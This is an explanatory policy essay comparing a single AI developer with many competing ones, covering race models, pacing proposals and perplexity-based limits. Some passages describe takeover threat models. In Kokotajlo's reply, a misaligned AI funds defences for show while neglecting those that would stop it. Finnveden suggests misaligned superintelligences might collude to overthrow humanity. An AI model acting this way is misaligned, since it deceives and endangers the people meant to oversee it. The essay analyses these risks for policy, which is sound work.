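The Decoder remarked that this view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't make the view wrong. A bigger difficulty is that new models overtake one another within weeks, while legislation usually takes years. OpenAI has also estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $4,000 today would cost $100 in a year and $2.50 in two, so society would have little time before almost anyone could use a new capability.

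OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. This supports the claim that developers learn things from real use that they don't learn from tests, but it also suggests that they can learn some of them before any customer has the model. OpenAI lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make it reconsider continuous deployment.

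### Spreading the defences

Buterin wants to make the world harder to attack, so that its safety doesn't depend on who has the best AI. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for faster progress in defensive technology that doesn't hand more power to a central authority. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, air filters have already slowed the virus, and cheap testers warn people when it is in a room. About 60% of people put on masks or stay at home when they should. That brings the average number of new infections per case below one, so the outbreak dies out without anyone taking emergency powers.

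Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. If attacking is easy, frightened people will accept a protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. Making defence easier removes the need for one. He also warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk", citing Covid, which may have come from government-funded research. A sole AI developer with government backing could make a similar mistake with nobody outside it able to respond.

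In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company's AI turns against humanity and wins. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the best AI can cover the countryside in factories by 2030, the second-best can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

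Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed in his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if the defenders had a friendly AI of similar ability. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then. A leading company might have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business, and its misaligned AI could then fund defensive projects for show while neglecting the ones that would stop it.

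Rivals that survived would still need to be close to the frontier. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would probably be too large, and said he would be more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to take more than three months. Tom Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that an AI takeover would need new physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders could manage with a six-month lag. He thought this made it more useful for even one lab to solve alignment, and counted it as a reason against having only one project.

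The gaps between the leading US labs in spring 2026 were near Kokotajlo's limit. But if progress speeds up, the same gap in months will mean a larger gap in capability. At ten times the recent pace, a three-month gap would equal 35 points on Epoch AI's index, well over the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Rivals that look evenly matched now could be far behind the leader when they are most needed as a check on it.

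Lukas Finnveden argued in the discussion that if there were several superintelligent systems and all were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Abram Demski doubted that more companies would produce much variety, because even hundreds would train on similar data with similar methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He thought people usually don't build defences before the harm arrives, and often don't afterwards.

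The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that his programme suits a world with decades to prepare, while powerful AI may be a few years away. He would start by making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which comes close to a common rule for all developers.

### Disaster without a culprit

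Competition could also cause a catastrophe without a rogue system or plotter. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how this could happen in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with many powerful actors. In his main story, companies buy software that manages their business better than people can. Companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all their workers.

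At first people get plenty of cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. Regulators can't keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

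In other versions of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and banks automate to avoid being left behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure rewards whichever company takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and that person usually rejoins them. Making one company's AI safe, or closing that company, would therefore not be enough. Somebody would have to reduce the pressure on all the companies.

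One objection is that an AI that truly served its company's owners wouldn't destroy the air they breathe. In Critch's story, the companies' real aims have become opaque, so the systems are not perfectly obedient. But even obedient systems might not be enough, because each owner could want everyone to stop and still gain individually by continuing, as fishing fleets do when they exhaust a fishery. The owners would also need a law or an agreement.

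Critch's story is a weaker argument for a single developer than it first appears, because the competition in it is among companies that use AI. One developer selling the same software to thousands of them would create much the same pressure. A sole developer could refuse to sell it, but that would rely on the kind of unchecked power that supporters of competition fear.

### One pretraining project and many competing firms

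Forethought describes a compromise between one developer and many, in which a limited project would only pretrain and safety-test models. In a fuller version of the proposal, the project would do all the West's large-scale pretraining. More than five private companies would compete to build products on its models, sell access and test for dangers specific to each use. The project could do further training only where its own work needed it, and the law would ban it from selling anything.

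This would keep the main safety benefit of a single developer, because no Western company could start a larger pretraining run to overtake another. Customers would also keep much of what competition gives them, including lower prices and a choice of suppliers. The project couldn't spend monopoly profits on lobbying, and engineers at the companies could examine its models for faults and secret loyalties.

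If a single project trained the base model for every company, the industry would lose variety in methods at the stage where a mistake spreads furthest. A hidden flaw in the model could reach every product built on it, and the companies might not recognise it as a flaw without an independently trained model for comparison. They would also have no other supplier if the project refused to serve them.

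Some racing would continue, because China would still be outside the arrangement and the companies would compete to get more out of the same base model. Buterin noted in early 2025 that costs were shifting from training a model to running it, as newer models used more computing power on each answer. A monopoly on pretraining slows development less as more of a model's ability comes from the computing power used to run it.

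The ban on commercial activity might not limit the project's power very much. The proposal lets the project train AI agents for AI research, so it could have the world's best automated researchers while the companies had slightly weaker models. That could make its staff dangerous even if they sold nothing. Someone would have to inspect the project closely and be able to stop it, and Hadshar and Davidson doubted that this same protection would hold for an ordinary merged project.

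Forethought suggests another arrangement without a single owner. Several developers would keep pretraining their own models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one.

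## The case for a speed limit that binds every developer

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals that don't. If everyone had to slow down together, a company could stop to fix a fault without a rival overtaking it. Supporters of a common rule care more about this protection than about the number of developers. Five developers under the same limit would each have time to test their systems and could still look for one another's mistakes.

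The number of developers would still matter somewhat, since each one adds another chance of an accident. But a common speed limit would give even companies only weeks apart in development time for safety work. The difficulty is finding a limit that somebody can measure and enforce.

### Amodei's proposals

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

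His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have, so they could check how the company trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these could be verified. Amodei considers the evaluators essential for verifying any limit, and compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks. Berkowitz reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within hours, though Hassabis added that the details needed work.

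In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
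- A powerful new model could not help develop more advanced successors for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The power to block models goes back to June, when Amodei proposed an agency that could block or withdraw models after testing them for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, much as the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder. A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was more cautious. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who explained that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. The draft left out the pacing ideas, partly because Anthropic was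 still working out whether it could turn them into legal language.

thezvi supports the November principles but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get around them. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He says that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, SB 53, alongside the policy it actually follows. He also says that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

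### How a waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to stop AI research from speeding itself up uncontrollably and to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes 120 days to build a model and that each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second model takes 60 days, the third 30, the fourth 15 and the fifth about a week. The table shows what happens if the company must wait after finishing each model before starting the next.

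| Wait after each model | Time to build five models | Time between the fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 1 week |
| 14 days | 9½ months | 3 weeks |
| 60 days | 15½ months | 10 weeks |
| 90 days | 19½ months | 14 weeks |

The wait matters most late in the sequence, when people would otherwise have only a week to understand a model. Anthropic's trial rule of 14 days would do little by comparison.

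The real delay would be shorter than in the table, because people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait. The rule also limits how often a company can advance but not how far it advances each time. A company with enough computing power could train one enormously more capable model and then wait its 90 days. The safety thresholds would have to account for such large jumps, and Amodei's proposal would also let a qualified agency extend the wait.

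A law would need tighter definitions than Anthropic's trial has. The trial exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts. The trial also applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law defined the frontier as the best model in the world, only the leader would have to wait, and a rival three months behind could use the time to catch up. Defining it as each company's own best model would make every company wait.

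### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The OpenAI proposal calls for limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. These would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow.

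Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman want many companies to succeed under these standards rather than one, so their proposal combines competition with a common limit. They don't say who would enforce the limit.

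OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to define the thresholds eight days earlier. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not specify a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

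### Perplexity as a yardstick

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki reports scores on a sample of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

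| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in perplexity scores have accompanied large changes in what models can do, although nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Developers can track the score during training, so a limit could stop a run partway. A limit on computing power would be easier to get around, because better algorithms let a company build a stronger model with the same chips. For this reason, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, preferred a limit based on perplexity.

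Comparing companies is much harder because they split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss (the sum of −ln *p*<sub>i</sub>) of 250. If one company's method splits the file into 300 tokens, its model scores 0.83. If another's splits it into 250 longer tokens, its model scores 1.00 and looks much weaker. A company could therefore stay within a limit by using longer tokens.

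Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models in the example 0.36 bits per byte. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft has already published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could do this because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures because they come from private code. Every company would need to use the same data, and an independent tester would have to run the test because a limit gives companies a reason to make their models look worse.

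A common test still wouldn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's level could have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become increasingly permissive.

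OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which seems necessary given these problems. thezvi thinks the most useful comparison at first is between successive models from the same company. Such comparisons would suit a limit on how quickly each company improves better than a single industry-wide cap. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but, according to thezvi, has not named a specific measure.

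### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

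The Accord sets no speed limit, so a company could train new models as fast as it liked and an auditor could still confirm that it had followed all its own procedures. The Accord may still help with a later limit. Amodei sees it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further the companies' commitment under the Accord to develop safety standards.

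| Proposal | Who enforces it | What they measure | What stops a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies and evaluators, with government help | Safety practices and the alignment of models | Not specified |
| Amodei, November | The federal government | Risk assessments and independent tests | A government block or a missed safety threshold; new models also face a 60–90 day wait before helping to build successors |
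| OpenAI, November | Nobody named | Perplexity and other evaluations | Reaching a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| White House Accord | Boards and auditors, voluntarily | Internal controls | Nothing |

Only Amodei's November outline has both a trigger and an enforcer with legal power, and it is not yet a bill.

### A ban, or no limit at all

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train such systems without understanding what goals the systems acquire, so a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with aims that don't include keeping people alive. If they are right, a single developer is enough to cause disaster. A long lead or a healthy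 market wouldn't prevent it, and a waiting period would only postpone it.

Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would get ahead, wants the benefits of AI, and believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

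thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a pause is mostly about whether China would comply. If he wouldn't, it depends on whether Anthropic can really build superintelligence safely and would notice if it couldn't. thezvi finds no explanation in the essay for his confidence about either.

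Others think a general slowdown is unnecessary or harmful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need one and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Companies can stop when their own tests find a problem, but that doesn't protect the public from a company that tests badly or ignores the results. President Trump objected that "whoever wins AI wins," Alberto reported. If he believes this, his government has little reason to want an American limit, which it would have to enforce.

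### Protection for incumbents

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Both companies have since voluntarily delayed some training, which at least partly answers Sacks.

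Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raises a different objection, that companies rich enough to employ many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that Amodei wants fewer hurdles for smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. A limit on the best models might help those companies, because they could keep improving while the leaders waited.

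This reply is weaker for a small company that reaches the frontier. If audits and evaluators cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion but 40% at one earning $50 million. A government could fund the audits with a levy on the largest companies, but it would still have to stop those companies from designing tests that suit their own methods.

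The problem is worse for open-weight developers, who can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A threshold based on monitorability could amount to a ban on open-weight models above a certain level, while closed models of equal ability stayed on sale. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so this would soon matter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept a perplexity cap. A ban might be justified if the models could help someone kill millions of people, but it would leave companies that sell closed models with fewer competitors.

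Le Pogam also asks who would restrain the regulator, since officials who could block any model would have a lot of power over the industry. Requiring them to persuade a court, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would limit that power but make it slower to use. A regulator that can only refuse permission is still less dangerous than a sole developer, because it doesn't have the models.

### Competition law

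Even if AI companies all want to slow down, antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do so. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to restrict output. If three labs privately agreed not to release stronger models before June, their customers could accuse them of forming a cartel.

A safety motive might not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The society argued that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Labs that claimed competition was making them careless would be arguing something similar.

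Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Joint safety standards are often lawful if they leave companies free to compete, but a promise not to build models above a certain level is closer to an agreement to restrict output. A law that set the limit would remove most of the legal difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government, and companies may lobby for such a law together. Each company can also decide on its own to slow down or publish its perplexity scores.

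The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants companies to set standards together while Congress works on a law, because legislation may take too long. The companies could probably share testing methods in the meantime. A speed limit agreed among the companies would be legally safer with an explicit exemption from Congress, but getting that exemption could take as long as passing the law.

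### Developers abroad

An American law would not bind a company in China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and didn't affect Chinese ones, two to four waits would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months.

That is probably too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower progress in the United States would slow them down too. American companies would also keep doing some research during each wait. Anthropic wants democracies to keep their lead in computing power. Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and try to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of models. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts in particular that China would push the frontier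 much further after catching up.

These measures could buy time for an American slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to join one, because the United States would be asking China to accept a speed limit while trying to keep the country behind. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

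The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It could build some trust between them, but it doesn't limit what either country develops. Until they agree on a limit that each can verify, an American rule can give developers a few months for safety work, and perhaps more if the chip controls remain effective.

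## What economic models say about the number of competitors

As an earlier example showed, a new developer's effect on its rivals can matter much more than its own chance of an accident. Economists have built models to find out whether that effect raises or lowers the risk. The developers in these models want to win and to avoid a catastrophe, and each decides how careful to be based on what it expects its rivals to do.

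The models give different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about how a developer wins and whose mistakes can cause a catastrophe.

### A leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams never finish.

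A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also what the second team can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as

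*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/*e*), or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were 0.4, the same lead would let it choose 0.5.

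The number of teams matters here only because it affects the best team's lead over the second-best. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average lead with *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams crowd into the same range. With full enmity, the winner's expected safety is also 1/(*n* + 1). Going from two teams to five therefore lowers expected safety from a third to a sixth and raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

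Halving the enmity among the five teams would bring the risk back down to about 67%, as would removing three of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and suggests that their enmity might be fairly low, because being first might not be worth much more than being second, or because a disaster might wreck the wider economy they all depend on.

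In this model, if one team is far ahead, having 50 teams behind it is no different from having two. This supports having a long lead more than it supports having few developers.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another. The table shows the risk of disaster with full enmity and capabilities spread from 0 to 2. This wider range makes capability matter more relative to precautions.

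| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race. If it knows that a rival is just behind, it has a strong reason to make the cut.

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With capabilities spread from 0 to 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

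These results depend on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), the weaker of two teams sometimes wins. The draft calls a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

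Learning about a rival's capability can make a race more or less dangerous. Two teams may cut corners if they discover that they are nearly level, or feel less pressure to do so if they discover that they are far apart. Emery and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. When luck matters more, it is often safer for everyone's capability to be public.

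They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk of disaster then grows as the loser's safety matters more, partly because the trailing team cuts more corners and partly because each team relies on the other to be careful.

Frontier labs can already compare their released models on public benchmarks, so they can't be kept completely ignorant of each other's capabilities. Keeping capabilities secret could also make an agreement to slow down harder to maintain, according to recent work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, as reported by Gan, an economist whose own model comes later in this section.

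### Why two rivals might be worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models developers who decide how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, and so more likely to win, but also more dangerous. The technology destroys everybody if it passes a certain threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

Polborn compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If explosions above a certain yield could do that, the danger would depend only on the largest bomb, however many smaller ones were built.

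A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anybody safer. So all the developers end up equally careful, at a level that depends only on the one that most wants to win.

Adding competitors makes that developer more careful. If it loosens its restrictions slightly, its chance of winning increases by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With more rivals, loosening them slightly is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe would kill the developer regardless of how many rivals it had.

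The table uses Polborn's formula for a case where the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Each developer values winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe. The columns differ in how strongly the contest favours the most powerful AI.

| Developers | Contest moderately favours the most powerful | Contest strongly favours the most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7% | 42% |
| Three | 6.1% | 39% |
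| Five | 4.5% | 32% |
| Ten | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would still be the safest, since it has nobody to beat. Polborn's result also requires that the most eager developer value avoiding the catastrophe at least as much as winning.

The table shows the safest stable outcome. An outcome is stable if no developer would gain by departing from it alone. Having no restrictions is always stable too, because one developer's caution achieves nothing if all the others are reckless. Polborn gives a reason to expect developers to settle on the safest stable outcome, but they might not.

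A more serious limitation is that the developers all share one threshold, so adding a developer never adds another chance of an accident. This is the extreme case described earlier, in which every failure has the same cause. If ten labs could each make their own fatal mistake, the additional accidents might easily cancel out the benefit of the additional caution.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

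In Polborn's model, developers can tighten their restrictions without using any resources. He later built a model with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago in which safety uses up resources. In that model, more competitors make the race more dangerous.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed increases a company's chance of building AGI first. Investing in safety makes doom less likely but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it arrives.

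There is also a critical number of companies below which a company expects to benefit from building AGI. Above it, the danger makes the expected value negative, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

To see how this can be rational, suppose (with invented numbers) that a company values winning safely at 10, a rival winning safely at 0 and doom at −100.

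| Chance that AGI causes doom | Expected value if the company wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −5 |
| 20% | −12 | −20 |

If the chance of doom is 20%, the company would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But if somebody is going to build it, the company is better off winning. With these values, building AGI stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom passes about 9%, and adding competitors can raise the chance above that.

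*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, which assigns a value to the option to wait. It calls the conditions under which companies rush into a losing investment the "suicide region". Making developers legally liable for harm, or sharing the prize, would reduce the incentive to rush. If developers verified one another's research, the race would slow during development, but its final stage could become less stable.

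Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. One plausible reason is that a company expecting to benefit from AGI has something to protect, so it puts some of the extra money into safety.

A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if there were only two or three companies, because it could reduce their safety work as well as their speed. With many companies, the same limit would help. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances.

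They also find a case for one kind of new competitor, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI. It could also encourage private companies to be more cautious, but only if they believe the project will stay cautious. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies may ask for regulation while racing because a common rule would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, even if they have no special concern for the public.

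### How much delay a lab will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the pressure to race. Its model covers development from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster gets the lab to that second milestone sooner but leaves less time to learn how to control the models. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

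A month's delay usually reduces the total hazard, and each further month reduces it by less. Gan calls the smallest reduction that makes a lab accept another month the lab's hurdle. A lab with a high hurdle stops slowing down early, so it goes faster. For labs that race, the hurdle is

*N*r + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

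Gan's main example has three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Their hurdle has three parts:

- Impatience adds 0.25%, since even a lab without rivals would like its reward sooner.
- The hazard that each lab leaves out of account adds 0.50%. When one lab slows down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. The combined reduction has to be three times as large before the delay is worth it to that lab, which turns r into 3r.
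- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%. A month's delay costs a lab about 1.7 percentage points of its one-in-three chance of winning. That is worth about 2.5% of what the lab has at stake, and the same factor of three turns it into 7.5%.

The total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25%, because the labs slow down together and no lab's odds of winning change. The table shows results for different numbers of labs. The hurdle for five labs comes from applying Gan's formula.

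| Who sets the pace | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

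The risk stops rising at four labs because at that point the labs already put everything except a fixed 5% for safety into capability research. With only one lab, the formula reduces to r, which is also the pace of labs under a common rule, so in this model five labs that obey such a rule are as safe as a monopoly.

The common rule in the table is drastic because it nearly stops capability research, leaving it only 0.06% of labs' computing power. A rule that could delay labs by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

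These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the contest sensitivity so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The row for three racing labs is therefore an input, and the other rows follow from it.

He also tries a less dangerous world in which three racing labs have a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the racing labs' hurdle is only 1.7% a month. Removing the prize for speed would close 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with about 91% in the original example. Both percentages are lower if the labs first start counting all the hazard they create, because the prize for speed and the uncounted hazard make each other worse. If the risk at full speed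 is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs behave as Gan assumes.

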